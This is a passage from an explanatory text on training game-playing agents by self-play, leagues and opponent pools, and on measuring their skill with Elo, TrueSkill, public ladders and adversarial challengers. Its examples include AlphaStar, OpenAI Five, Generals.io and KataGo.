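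The hard Atari games do not usually allow any of this, because the standard test fixes the starting point and gives no help. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, therefore has to learn to navigate unaided. While it plays, it learns which features of the screen change slowly, such as which part of a building its character is in. It then trains ten "options", skills that each raise or lower one of these features over several steps. The agent can choose an option as if it were a single action. In Montezuma's Revenge, a handful of options can replace the 70 decisions needed to reach the first key. Within 6% of the training time on Private Eye, the agent learned an option that walks all the way to the gun.

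The agent can learn these skills without any reward from the game, so it can learn to get around before it has scored. Averaged over five runs, Wayfarer scored about 4,200 points in Montezuma's Revenge, 12% below the human reference score, and about 34,400 in Private Eye, roughly half the human reference score. Removing the options cut its median score relative to human play across the ten games by more than half.

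In Pitfall!, Wayfarer learned to cross pits and travel underground, but neither it nor the other agents in the comparison achieved a positive average score. Agent57 had beaten the human score on that game in 2020, but it learned from many copies of the game at once. Wayfarer did worse than random play in Skiing, where the difficulty is the delayed penalty rather than exploration.

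## Choosing the opponents to train against

An Atari game stays as hard as its designers made it. Once an agent can clear every screen of Space Invaders, it learns little from further practice, and the experimenter has to find a harder game. An agent that learns a competitive game by self-play faces an opponent that improves along with it, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing harder levels.

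Self-play also makes match results more informative. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1. An agent that expects to beat a weak opponent 99% of the time starts the match with a value estimate of 0.98, so a win exceeds the estimate by only 0.02 and barely changes the policy. Against a copy of itself, its estimate is 0, so a win or a loss differs from the estimate by 1.

### Complex skills from simple contests

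Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, tested how much agents can learn from very simple games when their opponents are learning too. They built four contests in a realistic physics simulation. In Sumo, each player tries to knock the other over or push it out of a ring. In Kick and Defend, one player takes a penalty kick and the other keeps goal. The third game is a race to opposite ends of a field, and the fourth is the same race, except that one player only has to block the other. The players were four-legged "ants" and humanoids with 17 motorised joints.

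In Sumo, the humanoids learned a stable fighting stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Blockers learned to raise an arm, and runners then learned to duck under it. Kickers learned to feint left and right before shooting. Neither the rules nor the rewards specified ducking or feinting.

A humanoid that cannot stand will never win by luck, so Bansal and colleagues first rewarded simple skills such as standing and walking. They phased this reward out over roughly the first 10–15% of training, after which the agents learned to fight from the results of contests alone. Agents that kept the extra reward throughout lost clearly to those that did not. In Sumo, the agents that kept it learned only to stand up and move towards the middle of the ring.

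### How self-play goes in circles

In the simplified fighting game, attack beats throw, throw beats block, and block beats attack. Suppose an agent begins by always blocking. Training against that policy produces one that always throws, and training against the thrower produces one that always attacks. Each new policy beats the previous one in every round, so a graph of these results would suggest steady progress. But the attacker loses every round to the original blocker, so training against the attacker produces a policy that always blocks again.

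Part of the problem is that a neural network adjusts only to the games it plays, so it can forget skills those games don't require. If its opponents stop blocking, later updates can overwrite its ability to beat a blocker. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a related problem in StarCraft II. Some armies are harder to learn to use than others, so an agent may drop them before it has mastered them. Those armies then look weaker than they are, which gives the agent even less reason to try them again. Berner and colleagues call this narrowing "strategy collapse".

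Self-play can also become one-sided when each player has its own network. Bansal and colleagues found that in the race to opposite ends, one agent got ahead early in training and the other never recovered.

Cycles are mainly a danger in games with simultaneous moves or hidden information. Go has neither, and programs such as AlphaZero also combine self-play with search. In training, the network learns from this search, which tends to expose moves that work only when the opponent misses the right reply. The program also searches during matches, so it can find replies to unexpected moves. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar relied on their networks' trained responses alone, so varied training opponents mattered more. Go programs still need some variety, since they can misjudge types of positions that never arise in their own games.

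### Training against past copies

A simple precaution is to keep old copies of the agent and play some matches against them. OpenAI Five played its current self in 80% of training matches and past copies in the other 20%. Every ten training iterations, the system added a copy of the current agent to the pool. Each copy i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system chose it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. Whenever the current agent beat copy i, the system lowered that copy's score:

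qᵢ ← qᵢ − 0.01 / (N · pᵢ)

N is the number of copies. If the copy won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by pᵢ compensates for rarely chosen copies having few chances to lose. On average, each match against the pool therefore lowers a copy's score by 0.01 · wᵢ / N, where wᵢ is the current agent's win rate against that copy.

In a pool of 100 copies, over 10,000 matches, the score of a copy that always loses falls by 1, and that of a copy that wins half its matches falls by 0.5. If they started with equal scores, the system now chooses the stronger copy e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as often. Berner and colleagues could also measure progress from these scores. While the agent was improving quickly, old copies soon dropped out of use. Later, when progress slowed, the agent played against a much wider range of its past versions.

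Bansal and colleagues tested how far back the pool should reach. They trained Sumo agents with four rules for choosing opponents, then played the resulting agents against one another. The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three.

| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| The latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| The newest 20% of versions | 40% | 36% |
| The newest half | 63% | 36% |
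| All versions | 35% | 50% |

Training only against the latest version worked worst for both the ant and the humanoid, but the best rule for choosing opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a useful opponent, whereas a humanoid moving at random falls over within a few steps, so training against early humanoid versions wasted time.

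In fictitious self-play, each new policy is the best reply to an even mixture of all the earlier ones. Vinyals and colleagues note that in two-player zero-sum games this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium. The table below shows how this happens in the three-move game. The agent starts by blocking, and when two replies are equally good it switches to the new one.

| Policies in the pool | Blockers, throwers, attackers | Best reply | Average score of that reply |
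|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Throw | +1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | Throw | +0.5 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | Attack | +0.33 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | Block | +0.17 |
| 18 | 7, 5, 6 | Throw | +0.06 |

The pool approaches an equal split among the three moves, and the best reply to it gains less and less. But each policy in the pool plays only one move, so it loses every round to the move that beats it. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so an experimenter who deploys only the newest policy doesn't benefit from it. Some methods therefore train an extra network to imitate the average of all the past policies.

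Google DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong StarCraft II agents. One drawback of the method is that as an agent improves, more and more of its past versions are too weak for it to learn anything from.

### Choosing opponents that win

Prioritised fictitious self-play also draws from past policies, but favours the ones that beat the learner. If x is the learner's win rate against opponent i, the system chooses that opponent with probability

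P(i) = f(xᵢ) / (f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x_N))

where f gets smaller as x gets larger. AlphaStar's main agents chose past opponents in proportion to how often those opponents beat them, which is f(x) = 1 − x. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used f(x) = (1 − x)², which concentrates more heavily on difficult opponents. With three past opponents, the rules compare as follows.

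| Learner's win rate | Even mixture | f = 1 − x | f = (1 − x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% |

Gavin and Bronz compare these training methods directly, though in a drone simulation rather than a video game. Three simulated drones carrying nets chase a fourth, which learns to escape. In half the episodes, each side faced the other's latest policy, and in the rest it faced past policies chosen by the squared rule. Instead of a win rate, the rule used a score that also reflected how quickly the pursuers made a catch.

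Pursuers trained by plain self-play caught the strongest evader in 22.5% of episodes, while pursuers trained with the prioritised pool caught it in 88.4%. This comparison favours the prioritised pursuers, because they had trained against earlier versions of the same evader. The evader produced by plain self-play is a fairer test. The pursuers that had trained alongside it caught it in 50.9% of episodes, while the prioritised pursuers, which had never faced it, caught it in 93.3%.

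Weighting opponents by difficulty gives the greatest weight to any that the learner never beats, even though it learns as little from a certain loss as from a certain win.

### Matching by skill in Quake

Jaderberg and colleagues considered plain self-play too unstable for Quake Capture the Flag, so they trained a population of 30 agents together. To create even matches, the system estimated each agent's Elo rating from its training matches and favoured teammates and opponents of similar skill. A 400-point gap means the better side should win about 91% of the time, so pairing agents with similar ratings keeps the result uncertain.

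The population also gave agents varied partners, so no agent could rely on the habits of one teammate. Two professional games testers looked for weaknesses by playing the same pair of trained agents for twelve hours, and could talk to each other throughout. The testers won 25% of their games and drew 6%, so they found no weakness they could exploit every time. This result doesn't show how much the population contributed, because these agents also had evolved rewards and a more elaborate network than the simpler versions.

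### AlphaStar's league

All of these methods train agents to win. Google DeepMind argues that this is not enough in StarCraft II, and compares the alternative to practising with a friend who attacks a player's weak points, even with strategies that would fail against anyone else. AlphaStar's league, a set of agents kept to train against one another, included such partners, called exploiters.

| Agent | Number | Trains against | Purpose |
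|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one for each race | Current main agents, and past copies of every agent in the league | Beat everyone |
| Main exploiter | 3, one for each race | Current main agents only | Find weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | 6, two for each race | Past copies of every agent in the league | Find weaknesses that the whole league shares |

The league worked as follows:

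1. Every agent started from a network that had learned to imitate human games.
2. Each agent trained against its own selection of opponents. Main agents and league exploiters met the past copies that beat them more often than the rest.
3. From time to time, an agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league. By the end of training, the league had almost 900 players.
4. After adding a copy, an exploiter could go back to the imitation network and start again. This encouraged it to find a different strategy instead of refining the old one.
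5. Main agents then met the frozen exploiters and had to learn to beat them.

An exploiter can be useful without being a good player. In the three-move game, a policy that always attacks is easy to beat, but training against it teaches a main agent not to throw constantly.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the exploiters in a smaller experiment on one map, with one race. A league of main agents alone produced an agent rated 1540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. An agent rated 284 points above another, as the last is above the first, should win about 84% of their matches. In the same set of experiments, plain self-play produced an agent with a high Elo rating that forgot more, which the rating did not show. Forgetting was measured by an agent's worst results against its own past versions.

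In the full league, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which suggests that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. Vinyals and colleagues also calculated which mixture of the league's players would be hardest to exploit at each stage. The mixture consisted mostly of recent players, so old strategies were not returning to beat new ones.

### Whether the league is necessary

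Straka and colleagues describe these systems as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy by reinforcement learning, and the outer loop chooses that policy's opponents. They asked whether the outer loop is necessary or a well-tuned inner loop is enough. Their superhuman Generals.io agent had no outer loop, since it trained only against the current version of itself.

In 2026, Rudolph and colleagues compared training methods on standard small games with hidden information. After careful tuning, a generic policy-gradient method with a simple regulariser, an extra term that steadies training, matched or beat more specialised methods, including fictitious play and methods that build up a population of agents. Also in 2026, Sokota and colleagues used a single learner of this kind to reach superhuman play in Stratego, a large board game in which players hide the ranks of their pieces.

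The regulariser may explain why these agents don't cycle through strategies. A common one is an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices and which the Generals.io agent also had. In the three-move game, an agent that maximises its expected score plus c times the entropy plays each move with a probability proportional to e^(score/c). Suppose the opponent blocks 60% of the time, throws 30% and attacks 10%, and each reply answers the one before it. Without a bonus, the best replies are always to throw, then always to attack, then always to block, and so on forever. With c = 1, the cycle dies out.

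| Reply | Throw | Attack | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
| 2 | 33% | 42% | 25% |
| 3 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 4 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 5 | 35% | 32% | 32% |

With c = 0.5, the same calculation never settles. Plain self-play with a badly chosen bonus could therefore appear to need a league, which fits Rudolph and colleagues' emphasis on tuning. The example is favourable because the bonus pulls the agent towards equal thirds, which is also the equilibrium. In most games, the bonus pulls the agent away from the equilibrium, so researchers usually reduce it during training, as Straka and colleagues did.

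Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of their network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training iterations. They suggest that the average retains responses to opponents that the newest network no longer meets. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network was stronger than the newest one at every checkpoint of three large runs, by a mean of 65 Elo points. The lead was still 32 points at iteration 39,000. Maintaining the average takes almost no extra computing resources.

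The Generals.io result shows that a league isn't always necessary, but it doesn't show whether one would have helped. The ablations covered the averaging, the reward, the choice of training moves and the training schedules, but not the choice of opponents. The agent's record comes from ordinary matches, mostly on the game's public ladder. Searching for a strategy designed to beat it would be a harder test.

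The league's defenders can also argue that forgetting a strategy is a bigger problem in StarCraft II than in Generals.io. Building and using a new kind of army in StarCraft II takes thousands of correct steps, so an agent that forgets a strategy may never find it again. Every unit in Generals.io is the same, so lost skills are probably easier to relearn.

AlphaStar's main agent proved vulnerable to some uncommon counter-strategies, even though the league of opponents it trained against existed to find such weaknesses. The league also took a great deal of computation to run. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* proposes an improved league as a remedy. It gives exploiters, the agents trained to find weaknesses, specific goals, which made them much better at the task. It also trains agents to model what their opponent is doing and respond during the match.

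### The same fighting game with one learner and with two

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play the fighting game Street Fighter, first against the computer and then against other learners. In the single-player version, one agent had to beat 12 computer-controlled characters of increasing difficulty. The system chose training opponents by the 1 − x rule, so the agent spent most of its time on the characters that beat it.

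After 200 million training steps, the agent's win rate against each character was close to 100%. It completed the whole game, beating all 12 characters, more than 60% of the time. This is consistent with the win rates, since an agent that wins 96% of its fights will win 12 in a row about 61% of the time. The trained agent did better than people who had played for hours.

For the two-player version, both sides played the same character, Ryu. Li and colleagues started from an agent trained against the hardest computer-controlled Ryu and continued its training with five methods:

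- In independent learning, two agents train against each other's current policy.
- Two-timescale learning is the same, except that one side learns faster than the other.
- Fictitious self-play draws opponents from the past policies.
- Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) calculates an equilibrium mixture of the policies in its pool, trains a new policy against that mixture, and adds it to the pool.
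- The league follows AlphaStar's design, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters on each side.

Li and colleagues then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new challenger to beat it. The table gives figures for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen.

| Training method | Training steps, left side | Best Elo rating (left / right) | Challenger's win rate (left / right) |
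|---|---|---|---|
| Against the computer only | – | – | 99% / 99% |
| Independent learning | 46 million | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 million | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 million | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 million | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 million | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Computer-controlled Ryu | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

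The league and PSRO produced the highest ratings, which supports choosing opponents carefully. Fictitious self-play did no better than independent learning despite using more than five times as many steps, which matches Google DeepMind's experience in StarCraft II. But only the league's left-hand agent was rated higher than the computer-controlled Ryu on the same side.

Every method did worse against the challengers. An agent trained only against the computer lost 99% of its matches to a challenger, and the best two-player result was still an 88% loss rate. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and using well-timed low kicks. The league's exploiters found weaknesses during training, but the final agents still had many. At one stage, the right-hand main exploiter beat every earlier copy of the left-hand main agent with high probability.

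The single-player and two-player experiments differ in more than the opponent. The single-player agent faced 12 characters and pressed the raw buttons, while the two-player agents played only Ryu and could perform his special moves with a single action. The single-action moves probably matter little, because adding them to the single-player experiment did not significantly improve the win rate. The best-controlled comparison is between the agent trained only against the computer and the agents that continued training from it. Li and colleagues tested all of these agents with the same kind of challenger.

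The experiment doesn't settle the dispute over leagues. Li and colleagues used the same learning settings for every method to make the comparison fair, but Rudolph and colleagues' finding suggests that plain self-play needs its own tuning. The league trained for 14 times as many steps as independent learning, but independent learning had already stopped improving. More steps with the same settings would probably not have closed the gap, though better settings might have.

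### Deciding how much machinery to build

For a new game, plain self-play with a tuned entropy bonus is a sensible place to start, because the alternatives also use it as their inner loop. The experimenter should save copies of the agent at regular intervals and play the newest one against all of them. If it loses to some of the old copies, using those copies as opponents in a fifth of the training matches, as OpenAI did, is a fix that takes little extra computation because they need no further training.

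An agent that beats all its past copies can still lose to a strategy that none of them ever tried. Exploiters search for such strategies, but each one must be trained separately, and AlphaStar had three for every main agent. They make the most sense when people will play the agent repeatedly and look for its weaknesses. For a single match against a strong player, it may be better to use the same computation to train the main agent for longer.

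## Measuring skill when there is no absolute score

Rainbow's score of 17,143 points in the Atari game Beam Rider would stay the same if every other agent improved, whereas a win rate depends on the opponents. Straka and colleagues report that their Generals.io agent, using the same network throughout, won 88% of its games against people rated below 80 on the game's public ladder and 70% against people rated 100 or more.

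### Human-normalised scores

Points in one Atari game are not comparable with points in another, so researchers convert them to a common scale, the human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human reference score − random player's score)

An agent that scores the same as random play gets 0%, and one that matches the human reference gets 100%. In Beam Rider, where random play scores 364 and the human reference is 16,927, Rainbow gets 101%. In Private Eye, its 100 points come to 0.1%.

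A summary of an agent's scores across several games depends on the type of average. Across Beam Rider, Freeway, Private Eye, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, Rainbow's mean is 44% and its median is 3%. Castro uses the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that a few very high scores cannot dominate the result.

Castro also points out that papers report the undiscounted sum of rewards, while agents maximise a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, 200 points a hundred steps from now are worth about 73 points today, so an agent would choose 100 points now even though the 200 would give a higher published score. He recommends that papers state the discounts used in training and in scoring.

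### Elo ratings

In a competitive game, the only data are the players' results against one another. The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, turns these results into a rating R for each player. The predicted chance that player A beats player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In one of Straka and colleagues' calculations, their agent was 154 Elo points ahead of the next player. The exponent is −154/400 = −0.385, and 10^−0.385 is about 0.41, so the agent's expected score E is 1/1.41, or about 71%.

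| Lead in Elo points | Predicted share of wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 154 | 71% |
| 241 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |

After each game, the system corrects the rating by comparing the result y (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) with the prediction:

R_A ← R_A + K(y − E)

B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. With K = 10, a player with a 154-point lead gains 2.9 points for a win and drops 7.1 for a loss. If it wins 71% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it wins more often, its rating rises until its predicted win rate matches its actual one.

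Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no predicted result. Researchers therefore have to choose a reference point. Jaderberg and colleagues set one of Quake's scripted bots at 1,000, while Straka and colleagues started every player on the ladder at 1,500. A player rated 1,800 in one experiment may therefore be stronger or weaker than a player rated 1,800 in another.

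### Teams and uncertainty

For Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues added up the ratings of each team's members and put the two totals into the Elo formula. If one agent is rated 100 points above another, a team of two copies of the first is 200 points ahead of a team of two copies of the second and should win 76% of their matches.

Summing the players' ratings ignores teamwork, so two players who cover for each other get the same prediction as two strangers with the same ratings. In the evaluation matches, the players on both teams came at random from the set being tested, so a rating at least reflects how an agent does with many different partners.

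Elo also doesn't show how reliable a rating is. TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers designed for online games, stores two numbers for each player: μ, the best guess at the player's skill, and σ, the uncertainty of that guess. Each result moves μ, and σ shrinks as games accumulate. The larger σ is, the further one result moves μ, so a newcomer's rating changes much more than a veteran's. In Elo, someone has to choose K to get a similar effect.

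With these numbers, one can estimate the chance that A really is the stronger player:

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. If μ is 60 for A and 55 for B, and σ is 2 for both, the chance is 96%. If σ is 6 for both, it falls to 72%. This is different from A's chance of winning the next game, which also depends on luck.

The Generals.io ladder uses OpenSkill, a rating system from the same family, and displays μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate that rises as a player completes more games. In Straka and colleagues' reconstruction, new players start with μ = 50 and σ = 16.7, so their cautious rating is 0.

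Berner and colleagues rated OpenAI Five with TrueSkill, on a scale where a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80% of games. In Elo, that win rate corresponds to a lead of 241 points, so numbers from the two systems are not interchangeable. OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly to 200 early in training. Berner and colleagues suspect that this is partly an effect of the scale, because it is easier to learn to beat bad players consistently than good ones.

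### When one number misleads

Elo assumes that skill can be measured on a single scale, so that a player who beats a stronger opponent will also beat a weaker one. The simplified fighting game breaks this assumption. Suppose one player always attacks, one always throws and one always blocks. Each beats one of the others and loses to the third, so all three win half their matches and get the same rating. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, when the true chance is 0% or 100%.

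The table shows the ratings that best fit the results after a second player who always blocks joins, assuming every pair plays equally often and a draw counts as half a win.

| Player | Rating with one of each | Rating with two blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Thrower | 1500 | 1592 |
| Blocker | 1500 | 1500 |
| Attacker | 1500 | 1408 |

The thrower is now the top-rated player because there are more blockers for it to beat, although no player's strategy has changed. Its 184-point lead over the attacker implies that it should win 74% of their matches, but it loses all of them.

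Real games are less extreme, but the same thing can happen when a test pool contains many similar agents, such as saved copies from one training run. An agent that is good at beating them will get too high a rating. Publishing the results for each pair of players alongside the ratings lets readers look for low-rated opponents who regularly beat higher-rated ones.

Straka and colleagues list 24 ladder opponents who each played their agent at least ten times. The agent had a winning record against all of them. It went 184–65 against a player whose rating peaked at 106, but only 12–9 against one whose rating peaked at 100. That could be a small cycle, but 21 games are too few to rule out chance.

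### A fixed pool of opponents

The easiest way to check an agent's progress is to play each new version against opponents that never change. Experimenters need such a check throughout training, when it is impractical to ask professionals to play every few hours. OpenAI kept a pool of reference agents of known skill and automatically rated each version of OpenAI Five against them. If an agent's win rate against its training opponents stays at 50%, it may be improving as fast as they are or not at all. A rating against a fixed pool can distinguish these cases.

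A frozen Go program remains a valid opponent as long as someone keeps the code, because the rules of Go stay the same. Dota 2 changed during OpenAI's project, and for its published skill curve OpenAI tested every old version of its agent in the final version of the game. Berner and colleagues warn that this puts earlier versions at a disadvantage, since they trained under different rules. They think it contributes to a bend in the curve late in training, around the time they upgraded the game and gave the network control of buyback.

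Generals.io has a simulator fast enough for a much larger test. To compare reward schemes, Straka and colleagues saved 104 copies of their agents and had every pair play 256 games, about 1.4 million in total. They then fitted a single set of Elo ratings to the results.

A pool of opponents can reveal only the weaknesses that its members can exploit. If all of them came from the same training run, they probably miss the same weaknesses. Scripted bots and agents from other projects are useful additions even when they are weak, because they play differently.

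### A public ladder

A public ladder pairs strangers for ranked matches. Its players are more varied than the opponents a laboratory can provide, and they have a reason to try to win. Straka and colleagues put one fixed version of their agent on the Generals.io ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026, using two accounts to collect games faster. The agent ran on a laptop without a graphics processor and won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%). One of its accounts was first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped the period, with a lead of 2.7 to 20.4 points over the best other player.

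Ratings carry over from week to week, so the ten standings are not independent tests. The displayed rating also rewards frequent play, and the agent played far more than its rivals. Among the ten highest-rated players, the next most active had 403 games. Two opponents account for a third of the agent's games, so they heavily influence its overall win rate.

Straka and colleagues therefore collected every ranked game from those two months, 173,776 games among 14,616 players, and calculated new ratings from a common start. They merged accounts that they knew belonged to the same person. To find out how much of the agent's lead was due to luck, they drew 62 days at random from the 62 in the period, with repeats allowed, and recalculated all the ratings from those days. They did this 20,000 times and counted how often another player was rated at least as high as the agent.

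| Elo setting | Recent games that a rating reflects | Agent's lead | Chance that any other player rates as high | Chance among players with 100+ games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 10 | About 40 | 154 | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| K = 20 | About 20 | 137 | 6% | 3% |
| K = 40 | About 10 | 156 | 25% | 11% |

The lead is about the same in each row, but the chance that a rival will be rated as high rises from 0.3% to 25%. With K = 40, a rating mostly reflects a player's last ten games, and among thousands of players somebody is usually on a good run. K = 10 seems the better choice here because the agent did not learn during the two months, so its older games are as informative as its recent ones. Chess's governing body also uses K = 10 for established players rated 2,400 and above.

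OpenSkill gave similar results. Among players with at least 100 games, the chance that someone was at least as good as the agent was between 0.7% and 2.3%, depending on the settings. These figures assume that the uncertainty about a player does not grow during a break. When Straka and colleagues let it grow, using a rule they had guessed from the site's public ratings, the chance that the agent was the best fell from 98–99% to 65–72%. The agent still ranked first, but how certain it is that the agent is the best player on the ladder depends on how the ratings treat people who have stopped playing.

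### Matches against people

A ladder does not guarantee enough games against the best players. By 20 September 2026, the Generals.io agent had a 189–67 record against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time. If the two were equally strong, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. The agent's record against the other top player, shimatetsu, was 32–18. It would do that well against an equal opponent about 3% of the time, so this record is much weaker evidence that the agent is the stronger player.

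Famous matches between people and programs usually last only a few games. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match. If the two teams had been equally strong, OpenAI Five would still have had a 25% chance of winning 2–0. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is only slightly stronger evidence, because an equal player would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time. Such matches show that a program can compete with champions, but they give little information about how much better it is.

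After the match, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for OpenAI Five. Some people quit as soon as both sides had picked their heroes, before the game began. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. That figure may slightly understate its strength, because people often quit when they were losing.

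The 42 wins against OpenAI Five came from 29 teams, so 13 were by teams that had already beaten it. Those teams may have found a weakness in the agent, or they may just have been good. Most of the opponents were not professionals, so the 99% win rate is better evidence of how reliably the agent beat ordinary players than of its margin over champions.

For Quake, Jaderberg and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of first-person games and held five tournaments of eight players. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots and then seven matches with randomly assigned teammates and opponents, who could be people or agents. Nobody knew which of the others were agents, and the players could not talk to one another. Pairs of agents captured 16 more flags per match on average than pairs of people. No pair of people beat a pair of agents, but teams of one person and one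 agent did so about 5% of the time.

Once an agent beats every human player, its results against humans no longer distinguish it from a stronger agent. OpenAI's second training run produced an agent that beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of matches, but matches against OG would not have revealed this gap. Above human level, researchers have to compare agents with one another, so they again face the problem of choosing which agents to include in the pool.

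### Looking for weaknesses

The tests described so far measure how an agent does against opponents who play in their usual way. Exploitability measures how badly a fixed policy loses to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, it is the average score of the best possible reply. In the three-move game, a player who always throws has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always attacks wins every round. A player who throws 40% of the time and makes each of the other moves 30% of the time has an exploitability of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. A player who makes each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

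In a game as large as Quake or Dota 2, no one can calculate the best reply to an agent's strategy, so researchers look for a good one by training a challenger against the frozen agent or by giving people time to experiment. The result is a lower limit on how badly the agent can be beaten, since a better challenger might do more damage. A win shows that the agent has a weakness, but a failed challenge is little evidence that it has none unless the challenger had plenty of time and a capable learning method. Training a challenger is easier than training the original agent was, because the challenger's opponent doesn't change.

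Jaderberg and colleagues had the two professional testers look for weaknesses in the Quake agents, starting on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. The testers studied which routes the agents preferred, drew their own maps, and coordinated by voice to carry the flag along other routes. After six hours of practice, they were winning consistently.

In a second test, the game generated a new map for each match, and the human players won only 25% of their games. The agents had not changed. They had predictable habits on any given map, but people could learn those habits only if the map stayed the same.

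The three Quake tests gave very different results for the same type of agent, which a single rating would hide. Pairs of ordinary players never beat it, testers who could talk to each other won a quarter of their games on changing maps, and the testers won consistently on a map they could study. Something like the third test is the right choice for finding out whether an agent is safe to use against determined opponents.

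Straka and colleagues report no equivalent test of the Generals.io agent. Its most frequent opponent played it 249 times in two months and still lost three-quarters of the games, which suggests the agent has no obvious weakness.

### Weaknesses of Go programs

Even the best Go programs, which search ahead during play, can have such weaknesses. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player, beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The Asia Business Daily reports that Pelrine used tactics learned from another program, which the California organisation FAR AI had built to find KataGo's blind spots. That program played more than a million games to find them. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI, said that finding a weakness had been surprisingly easy.

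An adversarial policy is a program that wins by leading one particular opponent into mistakes, so it does not have to be good at Go in general. The result is a cycle between real players: professionals would beat Pelrine, an amateur, KataGo beats professionals without a handicap, and Pelrine beat KataGo. The usual ratings would put KataGo far above both, with no sign that Pelrine could win.

### The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

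In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game series. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes him as the first human to defeat the program, but Pelrine had already beaten it. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), a South Korean newspaper report, describes him more narrowly as the first player to beat KataGo in an official game.

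Shin received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, so he started with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. According to 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), Shin had five hours for the deciding game, plus one overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the handicap and extra time were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance, since people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms.

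| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned after 245 moves |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points after 290 moves |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points |

*이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) reports the first result. Three games are too few to show that Shin was the stronger player even with the handicap, since an equal player would win at least two of them half the time. The score is what we would expect from a fair handicap.

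Shin began the deciding game about 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning, and finished 11.5 ahead. If both figures count points in the same way, KataGo made up seven points but ran out of moves to recover the rest. The 99% estimate is a poor guide to a human's chances. Shin lost the first game despite the handicap, and Lee Sedol has said he lost to AI even with two stones, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*.

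In Go, handicaps can measure the skill gap between two players even when one would win every game without them. If KataGo wins every even game, its win rate is 100% whether it is slightly or vastly better than its opponent, but the opponent needs more handicap stones for a close match if the gap is larger. An experimenter could do the same in Generals.io by giving the human player extra troops at the start and increasing the number until each side wins about half the games.

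## Checking what carries over beyond the game

Most researchers who train agents on games hope to use the results elsewhere. The trained agent, the training method, and lessons about how agents learn might carry over. Each needs its own evidence, because a network that is useless outside Dota 2 can still come from a method that works on drones.

### More heroes and new versions of the game

OpenAI Five trained with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. For each training match, the system drew two teams of five at random from those 17, which allows about 4.9 million match-ups. All 117 heroes would allow about 22 quadrillion.

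Berner and colleagues compared the early training of agents with different numbers of heroes. An agent with 80 heroes needed about 25% more training than one with 17 to reach the same rating. They concluded that a full-scale run with the larger hero pool would probably reach a similar level.

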